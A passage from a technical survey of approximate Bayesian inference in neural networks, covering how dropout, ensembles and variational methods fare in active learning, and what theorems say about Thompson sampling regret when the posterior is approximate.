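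Pop and Fulop also tested whether the dropout network was confident where there was no data. They used a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, to give each digit a position on a plane. They then decoded points from across the plane into images and measured the dropout network's uncertainty about each one. The uncertainty was low across large areas away from the digits, where the decoded images resembled nothing in the training set.

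They took this as further evidence of mode collapse, but a network can be overconfident away from its data for several other reasons, as the previous section showed. They also use the term loosely. One of the works they cite for mode collapse in variational inference is about generative models, where the term has its other meaning.

To fix this, they trained three dropout networks from different random starts and averaged the predictions from all the networks' dropout passes. They tested this on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, starting with 200 images on CIFAR-10 and adding 100 per round up to 10,000. On both datasets, the dropout ensemble learned fastest, followed by an ensemble of three networks without dropout at prediction time, and then a single dropout network. On MNIST, the dropout ensemble also had a lower Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities, where lower is better)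 than the ensemble without dropout, 0.0244 against 0.0297.

An ensemble of dropout networks therefore performed better at active learning in these experiments. Pop and Fulop attribute this to better coverage of the posterior, but they acknowledge that this explanation depends on each network settling around a different mode.

### Other explanations for the ensemble's advantage

The skewed choices could have come from selecting images in batches. Similar images get similar uncertainty scores, so if an ambiguous 4 has the highest score in the pool, the next nine images may be much like it. Selecting the top ten would then produce a batch of near-duplicates, even if the uncertainty estimates were exact.

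BatchBALD, which Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal introduced in 2019, addresses this by scoring the batch as a whole. It measures the mutual information between the weights and all the labels together:

$$\mathrm{BatchBALD}(x_1,\dots,x_B)=I(y_1,\dots,y_B\,;\,w\mid x_1,\dots,x_B,D)$$

Suppose two equally likely networks give "yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for the same input, and a batch contains ten copies of that input. Each copy has a BALD score of 0.92 bits, so the separate scores add up to 9.2 bits. But learning which of the two networks is right provides at most 1 bit. The first label provides 0.92 bits, so the other nine together can add at most 0.08 bits. BatchBALD scores the batch jointly, so it gives a higher score to a batch that replaces those nine copies with more informative inputs.

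Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so the method adds one input at a time. *Active learning for photonic crystals* (Lopez, Loh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a greedy approximation with a factor of $1-1/e$, so the batch scores at least 63% as high as the best one.

Another explanation is that an ensemble is usually a better classifier than a single network, even when both train on the same images, so its faster learning combines the benefits of choosing better images and averaging predictions. To separate the two, one could train the same classifier on the images each method chose. Pop and Fulop did this for their two ensembles by training the plain ensemble on the images the dropout ensemble chose, but they did not report this test for the single network.

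*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents the same difficulty. It compares a Kalman-filter approximation of the posterior with ensembles and dropout. The Kalman-filter method was often far ahead before active selection began, so its choice of queries alone can't explain its final lead.

One of Pop and Fulop's results is hard to reconcile with their diagnosis. They measured BALD on 2,000 images from NotMNIST, a collection of the letters A to J in different fonts, and found that the ensemble's uncertainty was much smaller than the single network's and clustered around a few values. If the ensemble had recovered modes that the single network missed, one would expect more disagreement among its predictions on these unfamiliar letters. Pop and Fulop suggest that the ensemble had learned more general features.

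The result can't be an effect of combining networks, because BALD for an ensemble of $M$ dropout networks splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{BALD}_{\text{ensemble}}=\Big(H[\bar p]-\frac1M\sum_m H[\bar p_m]\Big)+\frac1M\sum_m\mathrm{BALD}_m$$

Here $\bar p_m$ is network $m$'s prediction averaged over its dropout passes, and $\bar p$ is the average of $\bar p_m$ over all the networks. The term in parentheses measures the disagreement between networks. It is never negative, because the entropy of an average is at least the average entropy, so the ensemble's score is never lower than the average score of its members.

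The lower scores on NotMNIST must mean that the ensemble's members were individually more certain than the single network. Each method chose its own training images, which may explain the difference. The comparison therefore reveals little about how many modes each method covered. All of these results are also averages of only three repetitions.

### When active learning loses to random selection

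Foong and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by comparing active with random selection separately for each method, so a method's general quality as a predictor affects both results. They also added one point at a time, which rules out redundancy within batches.

Their naval dataset has 11,934 data points about ship propulsion, each with 14 input variables. They chose it because they had seen active learning fail on it. Most of its variation lies along a single direction, so many points lie roughly between others, where mean-field inference and MC dropout tend to be overconfident.

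Each run started with five random points. The program then trained the model, labelled the point with the highest predictive variance and repeated this 50 times. The table gives the root mean squared error on the test set, averaged over 20 random seeds. The data are normalised, so a model that always predicts the mean has an error of about 1.

| Method | Selection | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
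|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Active | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | Active | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout | Active | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout | Random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Active selection cut the error by about two thirds for the Gaussian process, the reference for exact inference. It roughly tripled the error for the one-layer dropout network and made it six times as large for the one-layer mean-field network. After 50 labels chosen this way, the mean-field network predicted hardly better than a constant.

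The inputs form clusters at different distances from the origin. The Gaussian process picked points at the corners of every cluster, but the mean-field network skipped many clusters, including all those nearest the origin, and took too many points from clusters farther out. This fits the bound on the network's variance between data points.

Dropout also skipped many clusters, but for a different reason. Its uncertainty did not fall in clusters where it already had many labels, so it kept selecting points from them and wasted labels. Foong and colleagues cite an observation by Osband and colleagues that duplicating the training data leaves dropout's predictive distribution unchanged. In linear models, dropout's uncertainty doesn't shrink at all as data accumulate, provided the dropout rate and the penalty on large weights stay fixed.

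The harm was smaller in deeper networks. With four layers, the mean-field network did about equally well with active and random selection, partly because the error with random selection rose from 0.15 to 0.32 as depth increased. The most accurate mean-field network in the table has one layer and was trained on randomly selected points. Three-layer dropout gained about 10% from active selection, far less than the threefold improvement with the Gaussian process. Deep mean-field networks still oversampled points far from the origin.

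This is strong evidence that poor approximate inference can make active learning harmful, because the Gaussian process succeeded with closely related modelling assumptions. But it doesn't test mode collapse, because the theory behind the mean-field failure concerns independent weights, and Foong and colleagues didn't check whether an ensemble would have fixed the failure. One dataset, chosen because active learning fails on it, also can't show how common such failures are. The comparison has no reference for networks of finite width either, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would have taken too long to rerun after every query.

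### Better choices from the same network

An active learning program can sometimes choose much better examples to label without covering any more modes. In *Deeper Connections between Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes Speed-up Active Learning*, Tsymbalov, Makarychev and colleagues (2019) trained SchNet, a network that predicts the properties of molecules, to predict internal energy. They started with 10,000 of the about 134,000 molecules in the QM9 dataset and added 2,500 per round.

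Selecting the molecules with the highest dropout variance did no better than random selection. Selecting by the variance of a Gaussian process built from the same dropout samples halved the number of additional molecules needed to reach an error of 2 kcal/mol, from 15,000 with random selection to 7,500.

To build the Gaussian process, they passed pairs of molecules $x$ and $x'$ through the network with the same units switched off and measured how strongly the two outputs varied together. This gives a covariance $k(x,x')$. They then conditioned on a set of $N$ training molecules, which leaves the variance

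$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

The first term is the ordinary dropout variance. In the second, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ contains the covariances between $x$ and the training molecules, and $K$ contains those among the training molecules. This term subtracts the variance that the training molecules already account for. A molecule whose output rises and falls with theirs gets a score near zero, even if its dropout variance is high. The correction addresses the fault that made dropout keep selecting from the same clusters on the naval data.

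The method also spreads out each batch. After selecting a molecule $x'$, the program lowers the variance of every other candidate without retraining the network:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{new}}(x)=\sigma^2(x)-\frac{k(x,x'\mid X)^2}{\sigma^2(x')}$$

Here $k(x,x'\mid X)$ is the covariance that remains after conditioning on the molecules selected so far. If two candidates each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9, selecting one lowers the other's variance to 0.19, so an unrelated candidate with a variance of 0.5 now ranks above it. Without this update, the selected candidates can be very similar. In a two-dimensional example, Tsymbalov and colleagues found that the five candidates with the highest dropout variance all lay in the same corner.

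The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of discounting familiar molecules from the benefit of spreading out the batch, which could be large with 2,500 molecules per round. But neither change adds a mode, because every covariance comes from one trained network. So missing modes aren't needed to explain why dropout variance did so poorly here.

The method also had the lowest errors overall on six regression datasets with at least 18 input variables, where the program selected 200 points in each of 16 rounds. On a dataset of airline delays, its error started much higher than that of the other methods and became the lowest only after about 300 rounds.

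### Successes with approximate uncertainty

Even a very simple approximation can work well for choosing which examples to label. Lopez and colleagues predicted the band gap size of *photonic crystals*, repeating structures that can block a range of light frequencies (the band gap). Calculating this size normally requires a slow simulation. Their network had independent Gaussians on its last-layer weights and fixed values for all the others. They started with 50 designs from a dataset of 11,376 and added the 50 with the highest variance in each round.

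On average over ten runs, it needed 935 labels to match the accuracy that random selection reached with 2,500, a 2.7-fold reduction (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 2.91). An ensemble of ten networks did about equally well, so any additional modes the networks reached brought no visible benefit.

This does not contradict the naval result, because the variance only has to rank the designs usefully. Lopez and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.76 between the variance and the squared error across test designs. With features $\phi_i(x)$, the variance is

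$$s(x)=\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,\phi_i(x)^2+\sigma_b^2$$

so it is high for designs with large features. This works well if those designs also tend to have large errors. The data may have helped too, since all the designs came from one random procedure, with no obvious equivalent of the naval clusters near the origin. Selecting in batches wasn't a serious problem either: the closest designs in a batch were farther apart than in randomly selected batches.

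Active learning has a longer record of success with *interatomic potentials*, models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. Each label comes from a quantum-mechanical calculation that can take hours. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than 70 studies and finds that active learning often cut the number of calculations by a factor of ten for models of a specific material or molecule.

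In one simulation of lithium, active learning needed only about 50 extra calculations, and the simulation never failed. A baseline that added a calculation at fixed intervals used 1,500 and still failed. The selection rule measures how much a new arrangement of atoms would enlarge the volume spanned by the features of the training set, not how much models disagree. Success with such a rule is therefore no evidence that a neural network's posterior uncertainty is accurate.

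Many other studies in this field rely on disagreement, usually among three to eight networks. Chepkasov and colleagues report that in several recent comparisons, this disagreement correlated only weakly and unreliably with the true error. They consider calibrating uncertainty on unlabelled candidates a largely unsolved problem. In at least one case, random selection outperformed active learning because the active learner had picked extreme or distorted arrangements irrelevant to the task.

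Interatomic potentials also show a stronger form of the feedback described above, because the candidates often come from simulations run with the current model. If the model wrongly assigns a high energy to an arrangement of atoms, the simulation tends to avoid it, and uncertainty-based sampling can't select an arrangement that the simulation never visits.

Chepkasov and colleagues describe a study of 112 materials in which the models had very small test errors but, for about 9% of the materials, predicted qualitatively wrong behaviour in rare events. The model of copper iodide, for example, had not learned a defect that forms spontaneously. The researchers corrected the problem with about 300 additional calculations, which they chose by favouring uncertain arrangements and penalising those with implausibly high predicted energies.

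Some programs instead push the simulation towards arrangements of atoms on which several networks disagree. In acetylacetone, this produced 90 proton transfers within the molecule in half a nanosecond of simulated time, while an ordinary simulation at the same temperature produced none. The technique still depends on disagreement, so it can't be expected to find errors that all the networks share.

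### Active learning as a test of uncertainty

Researchers often use active learning to compare uncertainty methods, assuming that better uncertainty estimates lead to more useful labels. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026) tested this assumption on images that several people had labelled. The repeated labels let them estimate the true probability of each label, and from that the model's *excess error*, which is how far its error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. They call this "regret", but it differs from the regret used for bandits. For an exact posterior, BALD equals the expected excess error in log loss at an input.

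They then selected the images with the largest true excess error, which would not be available in practice, on seven image datasets, including photographs of plankton and trees. When the networks trained on a single label per image, this method did worse than random selection in every run on six of the seven datasets, lowering average accuracy by between 1% and 7.4%. When the networks trained on the full range of people's labels, the results stayed within 3% of random selection. Across both settings, selecting by standard uncertainty scores from the same network beat selecting by true excess error in 79 of 81 comparisons.

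The reason is that a large error at one input doesn't mean that labelling it will improve predictions elsewhere. The ideal score for choosing a single label is the *expected error reduction*:

$$s(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[E(x',D)-E\big(x',D\cup\{(x,y)\}\big)\Big]$$

where $E(x',D)$ is the excess error at a test input $x'$ after training on $D$. Suppose one strange image has an excess error of 3 and resembles nothing else, while each of 100 similar images has an excess error of 0.5. Labelling the strange image can remove at most about 3 from the total, but one label in the group could remove up to 50. A program that selects by excess error still picks the strange image.

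On a dataset of faces labelled with apparent ages, however, selecting by true excess error beat random selection, typically reducing the test error by 2.8% or 7.5% depending on the training labels. In their photonics study, Lopez and colleagues similarly selected the designs with the largest true errors, and described this rule as an upper bound on what greedy uncertainty-based selection could achieve. The results of Paplhám and colleagues show that such a rule doesn't give an upper bound in general.

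They also compared 14 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10, starting with 1,000 labelled images and adding 1,000 in each of nine rounds. The table gives the results for five of them. Random selection with an ordinary network averaged 77.6% accuracy over the nine rounds.

| Method | Average accuracy during active learning | Accuracy after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 83.1% | 95.9% |
| MC dropout (10% rate) | 78.6% | 94.9% |
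| Last-layer Laplace | 77.5% | 94.8% |
| DDU | 67.3% | 95.2% |
| Mean-field | 62.3% | 89.1% |

Dropout and the Laplace approximation used the same underlying network as the random baseline, so comparing them with the baseline isolates the effect of selection. Dropout gained one percentage point, and Laplace gained nothing. The ensemble gained 5.5 points, but some of this came from averaging the networks' predictions. The mean-field network did badly partly because it was a weaker classifier even when trained on all the data.

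DDU, which scores inputs by how unusual their features are, was one of the two best methods at detecting unfamiliar images but the second worst at active learning. A weak classifier probably doesn't explain its poor active learning result, because DDU was as accurate as most other methods after full training. Images with unusual features may not be useful to label.

The same study also compared 31 selection rules that all retrained the same type of network. Rules with higher accuracy also tended to produce networks with lower average excess error in log loss (rank correlation 0.76). But accuracy was only weakly related to how well the networks' uncertainty ranked their errors (0.17), so a good active-learning score is mostly a sign of a good predictor.

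Farquhar also found that the average loss on the labelled data tends to overestimate the loss on the whole population, because active learning selects unusual inputs. Weighting the training examples can correct for this, which changes the training loss but not the family of approximate posteriors. Farquhar tried this weighting with MC dropout and with a Radial network, a variant of mean-field inference whose sampled weights stay closer to their means.

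Without the correction, the Radial network was slightly better than dropout on a version of MNIST with unequal class sizes, but with the correction, dropout was noticeably better. On pictures of clothing, the Radial network was better in both cases. The result of an active learning comparison can thus depend on a training detail unrelated to how well each method approximates the posterior.

The correction made both methods slightly worse, although it greatly improved a linear regression model. Farquhar suggests that two biases partly cancel in neural networks, since overfitting makes the training loss too low and oversampling hard examples makes it too high.

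He proposes *active testing* as a possible alternative. It uses a fixed model's uncertainty to choose which test examples to label, so as to estimate the model's error with as few labels as possible. Because the model is fixed, the choice of labels can't improve it by accident. In his experiments, the Radial network guided this choice better than dropout on both datasets, but he cautions that active testing may have its own flaws.

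## What is proved about Thompson sampling with a wrong posterior

In the naval experiment, active learning did badly over 50 labels, but the experiment couldn't show whether the program would have recovered with more data. Several theorems address this question for Thompson sampling. Most of them concern the *k-armed bandit*, a problem with $k$ actions, or *arms*, each with its own unknown mean reward. Each draw from the posterior then consists of one mean for each arm.

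With the exact posterior and under standard assumptions, Thompson sampling's regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$. This is *sublinear*, so the average regret per round tends to zero. Phan and colleagues asked whether this guarantee still holds when the algorithm samples from an approximate posterior.

### A two-armed example

In Phan and colleagues' example, arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.6 and arm 2 has a mean reward of 0.5, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. The prior reverses this ranking, giving arm 1 a mean of 0.1 and arm 2 a mean of 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared the exact posterior with two approximations that keep its mean, one that multiplies every standard deviation by 0.3 and one that multiplies it by 4.5.

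The program pulls arm 1 when its draw for arm 1 exceeds its draw for arm 2. In the first round, the difference between the draws has a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx0.71$, so under the exact posterior the probability of pulling arm 1 is $\Phi(-0.8/0.71)\approx0.13$. After many pulls of arm 2, the posterior for that arm's mean reward is concentrated near 0.5, and only the uncertainty about arm 1 remains. The probability is then $\Phi(-0.4/0.5)\approx0.21$.

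| Sampling from | Chance of trying arm 1 in round one | Chance per round once arm 2 is well known |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Narrowed (standard deviations × 0.3) | 0.00008 | 0.004 |
| Widened (standard deviations × 4.5) | 0.40 | 0.43 |

At these rates, exact sampling takes about five rounds on average to try arm 1, and narrowed sampling takes about 260. About two thirds of narrowed runs would not try arm 1 in the first 100 rounds. Yet a single reward of 0.6, the arm's average, would reverse the ranking by raising its posterior mean from 0.1 to 0.53.

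Phan and colleagues simulated each version 1,000 times for 100 rounds, and both approximations had higher average regret than exact sampling. Narrowed sampling mostly picked arm 2, and its final posterior still did not show which arm was better. Widened sampling gathered enough data to identify arm 1 as better but still picked arm 2 too often. For example, after 50 typical pulls of each arm, sampling from the exact posterior picks arm 2 in less than 1% of rounds, while sampling from the widened one picks it in 29%.

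The narrowed sampler would still try arm 1 eventually, because its chance of picking that arm stays near 0.004 per round. Regret grows linearly only if the approximation makes the sampler pick the better arm even less often.

### Linear regret from too little exploration

Suppose that $q$ is the exact posterior $p$ with every setting in which arm 1 is better removed. If $p$ gives probability $z$ to arm 2 being better, then $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\log z$, as for any missed mode. Thompson sampling with $q$ picks arm 2 in every round, so if arm 1 is in fact better, it loses the difference between the arms each time.

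The program only collects data from arm 2. Phan and colleagues assume that, under the prior, arm 2's mean is independent of the difference between the arms. This would be reasonable if arm 1 were the same product as arm 2 with an added feature of unknown value. Rewards from arm 2 then carry no information about which arm is better, so $z$ never changes and the approximation's error stays constant. With $z=0.95$, the divergence is only 0.05 nats in every round, yet regret is linear.

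Phan and colleagues prove this for every α-divergence with α below 1, which includes the one that variational inference minimises (α = 0). The smaller the permitted error, the more probability the prior has to place on the wrong arm. For any prior of this kind, some constant error is large enough to allow linear regret. They suspect that regret may become sublinear below that level of error, but have not proved it.

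The independence assumption keeps $z$ exactly constant, but similar neglect can happen without it. The assumption doesn't hold in the two-armed example, because the arms are independent. If the settings in which arm 1 is better are cut out, the program never tries arm 1, yet the divergence is only 0.14 nats in round one and about 0.24 nats once the program knows arm 2 well. With the narrowed Gaussian, the divergence is 1.5 nats, but the program eventually tries arm 1. The size of the divergence is therefore a poor guide to regret.

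### Linear regret from too much exploration

For α above 0, an approximation can also make the program choose the wrong arm too often, however much data it has. One such approximation divides the exact posterior's density by some $r>1$ wherever arm 1 is better and moves the removed mass to the settings in which arm 2 is better. The program then picks arm 2 with probability at least $1-1/r$ in every round, even if arm 1 is better.

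At α = 1, the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is at most $\log r$. An error of 0.1 nats therefore allows $r=e^{0.1}\approx1.105$, at which Thompson sampling chooses the wrong arm at least 9.5% of the time. This can continue even when the posterior probability that arm 1 is better is close to 1, because $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ gives little weight to the unlikely settings where it is not. The theorem requires only two arms and a prior that gives the wrong arm some chance of being the better one. Using such an approximation in a tenth of the rounds is enough to make regret linear.

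| Value of α | How a constant error can cause linear regret | Does occasional random exploration guarantee sublinear regret? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | Too little exploration | Yes |
| Between 0 and 1 | Too little or too much | No |
| 1 or above | Too much | No |

### Forcing the program to explore

A simple remedy for too little exploration is to pick an arm uniformly at random with probability $p_t$ in round $t$, and otherwise sample from the approximate posterior as before. The probabilities must tend to zero, so that random choices take up a vanishing share of the rounds, but their sum must be infinite, so that random choices never stop. The choice $p_t=1/t$ satisfies both conditions, and gives about 7 random rounds in the first thousand and 14 in the first million. The choice $p_t=1/t^2$ fails the second condition, because the expected number of random rounds is only 1.6, even over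 an infinite run.

Phan and colleagues prove that, for α at or below 0, this restores sublinear regret for any number of arms and a constant error of any size. Their theorem covers Gaussian rewards with a known common variance and an independent Gaussian prior. It also covers rewards from one-parameter exponential families, such as yes-or-no rewards, if the possible parameters lie in a bounded range and the prior density is bounded above and away from zero on that range.

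The proof has three steps:

1. The program tries every arm infinitely often, so the exact posterior becomes certain of the best arm.
2. Suppose the approximation kept choosing a wrong arm with some fixed probability $d$. At α = 0, the divergence contains the term $d\log(d/\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the posterior probability that this arm is best. As $\pi$ falls to zero, the term grows without limit and eventually exceeds any constant error bound. The approximation must therefore become certain of the best arm too.
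3. Wrong choices then make up a vanishing share of the rounds, and so do the random ones.

The theorem gives no rate, and the second step can take a very long time. With two arms and an error bound of 1.5 nats, an approximation can keep choosing the wrong arm in 10% of rounds until the posterior probability that this arm is best falls to about one in 80 million.

In the two-armed simulation, adding random choices at rate $1/t$ reduced the narrowed sampler's regret but did not help the widened sampler, which had already collected the data it needed.

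### Worst cases and actual approximations

The negative theorems show that some approximations with a small error fail, but not that variational inference or any other particular method does. Each construction uses knowledge of which arm is better to move probability away from that arm, which no real algorithm could do on purpose. Phan and colleagues stress that low regret remains possible, and prove only that a small constant divergence doesn't guarantee it.

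They also simulated two actual approximations, mean-field variational inference and an ensemble of five models, on a problem with 50 arms whose means were correlated under the prior. Over 3,000 rounds, forced exploration at rate $50/t$, or about 250 random choices in total, lowered the regret of both.

A further test separated the direct harm of bad draws from the harm of bad data. The approximations had substantially lower regret when they used a posterior built on data from exact sampling. Exact sampling did about as badly as the approximations when it used a posterior built on their data. Most of the harm therefore came from the data that the approximations failed to collect.

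The exact posterior in this simulation is a single Gaussian, so the mean-field approximation explores too little because its variance is small, not because it misses a mode.

### Bounding the error from both sides

Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error*, object that the positive result above is mostly due to forced exploration and gives no rate. They instead place a stronger condition on the approximation. Two α-divergences, one with α above 1 and the other with α below 0, must stay below a constant, which can be any finite number.

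For arms with yes-or-no rewards, they prove that regret then grows only like $\log T$, the best possible order for a fixed problem. Unlike Thompson sampling, the algorithm picks the arm whose approximate posterior has the highest upper quantile. It raises the quantile level over time on a schedule adapted to the approximation error.

The case α = 2 shows why the condition excludes a missed mode. Let $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ be the probabilities that the posterior and its approximation give to a region $A$. A divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ means that $\int p^2/q\le1+2\varepsilon$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the part of this integral over $A$ is at least $P(A)^2/Q(A)$, so

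$$Q(A)\ge\frac{P(A)^2}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, an approximation must give at least 8% of its mass to a mode that holds half of the posterior. Omitting the mode would make the divergence infinite. A bound at α = −1 gives the same inequality with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged, which prevents the approximation from putting much mass where the posterior has little. If the posterior gives a region 0.01% of its mass, the approximation can give it at most 1.7%.

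A Gaussian has some density everywhere, so it never leaves out a mode completely. If a Gaussian approximation covers only the component at 3 in the earlier mixture with components at −3 and 3, the divergence is 0.69 nats at α = 0 and about $5\times10^{14}$ at α = 2. The theorem still applies, but a constant that large makes its guarantee useless.

The condition is less strict about variance. The theorem needs a finite divergence at only one value of α above 1. The narrowed Gaussian in the two-armed example has a finite divergence for α between 1 and about 1.1, although its divergence at α = 2 is infinite.

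*Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) extends the approach to Thompson sampling. In a *linear bandit*, a list of $d$ numbers describes each action, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of these numbers with unknown weights. Under the two-sided condition, the regret bound has the same order as with exact inference, $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors.

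Only the constants in the bound get worse. The bound depends on the probability that a draw is optimistic by at least one standard deviation in a given direction, which is 0.16 for a Gaussian. With α = 2 and $\varepsilon=1$, the inequality above guarantees a probability of only $0.16^2/3\approx0.008$, which makes the main part of the bound about 19 times as large.

In their experiments, an approximation that ignored correlations and needed less computation had regret similar to that of exact inference, with up to 20 dimensions and 1,000 rounds. The posteriors were again Gaussian, so the experiments did not test the effect of missing modes.

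The two-sided condition is hard to use because checking it requires the exact posterior, and ordinary variational inference reduces only the divergence at α = 0.

### How many models an ensemble needs

*Ensemble sampling* keeps several models, gives each its own random perturbations, and picks one at random in each round to choose the action. Phan and colleagues restate a bound that follows from Lu and Van Roy's 2017 analysis. For $k$ arms, an ensemble of

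$$M\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2kT}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

models adds at most $(\varepsilon+\delta)\Delta T$ to the regret of exact Thompson sampling, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the best and worst arms. With two arms, 1,000 rounds, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formula requires about 7,000 models, and the extra regret can still be 11% of $\Delta$ per round.

For any fixed $\varepsilon$, the extra term grows linearly in $T$. Reducing it to order $\sqrt T$ would require $\varepsilon$ to shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, and the number of models would then have to grow faster than the number of rounds. Phan and colleagues show that with forced exploration, an ensemble whose size grows only like $\log T$ has sublinear regret.

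These ensemble sizes are sufficient, so they don't imply that an ensemble of five must fail. The 2017 bound may also not be the best available, since *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites three papers on ensemble sampling from 2022 to 2024.

### Sampling with an error that shrinks

Another way to restore the guarantee is to make the approximation more accurate over time. Langevin methods do this by taking gradient steps on the log posterior and adding noise. More computation gives a more accurate sample.

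Jorge, Dimitrakakis and Basu (2024), in *Isoperimetry is All We Need*, apply this to reinforcement learning. In each episode, the program draws a model of its environment from the approximate posterior and follows the best behaviour for that model until the episode ends. They prove that the extra regret in episode $l$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon_l}$, where $\varepsilon_l$ is the smaller of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions for that episode.

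If the divergence stays at 0.01 for 10,000 episodes, its square roots add up to 1,000. If it falls as $0.01/l$, where $l$ is the episode number, they add up to only about 20, and the total grows like the square root of the number of episodes. If an approximation keeps missing a mode, its divergence can't fall this way unless the posterior probability of that mode also goes to zero.

Most earlier guarantees for Langevin methods assumed linear models or *log-concave* posteriors, which have a single peak. Jorge and colleagues require a weaker property, the *log-Sobolev inequality*, which allows several modes. A larger constant in this inequality means that Langevin's noisy gradient steps converge faster. To get regret of order $\sqrt T$, they need the constant to grow in proportion to the amount of data. They prove that it does for log-concave posteriors and for mixtures of them with overlapping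 components.

Well-separated modes remain difficult. Under the general result they use, a barrier 5 nats deep can lower the constant by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The bound on the number of gradient evaluations grows with the inverse square of the constant, so it could rise by a factor of nearly 500 million.

Wang and colleagues reduce the computation to one Langevin step per reward. After each pull, their algorithm takes a noisy gradient step using the new reward and averages the result with its current estimate. It chooses arms by sampling from a Gaussian around each arm's estimate. They prove regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ arms, up to logarithmic factors, but they assume log-concavity. This assumption rules out a second peak, so a Gaussian around one estimate is enough.

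### Why proofs widen even the exact posterior

Proofs for linear bandits often use draws from a distribution wider than the exact posterior. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, explain this as *tempering*, which raises the likelihood to a power β below 1:

$$p_\beta(w\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w)^{\beta}\,p(w)$$

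Tempering with $\beta<1$ widens the posterior, whereas the cold posteriors that improved image classifiers are narrower than the ordinary posterior. Once there is enough data to outweigh the prior, tempering multiplies the variance by about $1/\beta$. Jaiswal and colleagues choose $\beta=1/d$ for $d$ dimensions, which makes the standard deviations about $\sqrt d$ times as large.

The proof requires a reasonable chance that a draw is optimistic, meaning that the best action's value under the draw is at least its true value. Otherwise the program may never try that action. In $d$ dimensions, the estimate of the best action's value can be about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations too low. With $d=25$, a draw from the original posterior would have to be at least 5 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 0.0000003. Making the posterior five times as wide reduces this to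 one standard deviation, which has a probability of 0.16.

The resulting regret bound is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T\log T$. Jaiswal and colleagues also construct a problem on which sampling with this much widening has regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$. The best possible order for linear bandits is $d\sqrt T$, so the widening increases regret by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, which is 10 in 100 dimensions.

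Without widening the posterior, their upper bound grows exponentially with $d$. This doesn't prove that the exact posterior explores too little, because an upper bound can be far above the actual regret. The bound is also for a fixed, possibly unfavourable, set of true weights. Huang, Lam and Zhang note that earlier work has shown that linear Thompson sampling has the optimal rate when regret is averaged over the prior.

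### How far the results reach neural networks

Phan and colleagues prove that the divergence between two distributions over the best arm is never larger than the divergence between the underlying distributions over parameters. Their theorem on forced exploration depends only on the divergence over the best arm. An approximation that omits only copies of a network with its hidden units reordered can therefore be far from the posterior over weights and still choose every action with the right probability.

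The proof of linear regret is harder to apply to neural networks. Its main assumption is that rewards from the chosen arm carry no information about which arm is better. A neural network usually shares weights between actions, so rewards from one action also change its predictions for the others. The program could then return to a neglected action, or the network could become confidently wrong about an action it has never tried.

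Forced exploration also becomes less practical when there are many actions. Suppose a website chooses among 1,000 stories for each visitor. If it picks a story at random with probability $1/t$ on visit $t$, it will make only about 14 random picks in the first million visits, leaving nearly all the neglected stories untested. The theorem doesn't cover rewards that also depend on the visitor, where the website may have to try each story on many kinds of visitors.

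The guarantees with good rates need assumptions that ordinary networks don't satisfy. The linear results can apply if a network's features are frozen and the expected reward really is a weighted sum of them. Jaiswal and colleagues assume that the data determine a single best parameter setting, around which the posterior becomes approximately Gaussian. A network usually has no single best setting, because swapping two of its hidden units gives another that fits equally well.

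The theory of Jorge and colleagues comes closest to covering a full network. They show that a posterior satisfies the log-Sobolev inequality if the prior does and the likelihood ratios between models are bounded. Some Bayesian neural networks meet these conditions. But they couldn't prove in general that the inequality's constant grows with the data, and by the argument about barriers it could instead shrink exponentially. If the log-likelihood of each observation can differ by up to 0.1 nats between models, 100 observations could lower the constant by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million.

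They also tested their method with a neural network model of a simulated robot arm, though they acknowledged that its posterior might not satisfy the inequality. The method learned the task quickly, and TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did not find an equally good policy in a similar time.

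## Bandit and Bayesian optimisation experiments with neural networks

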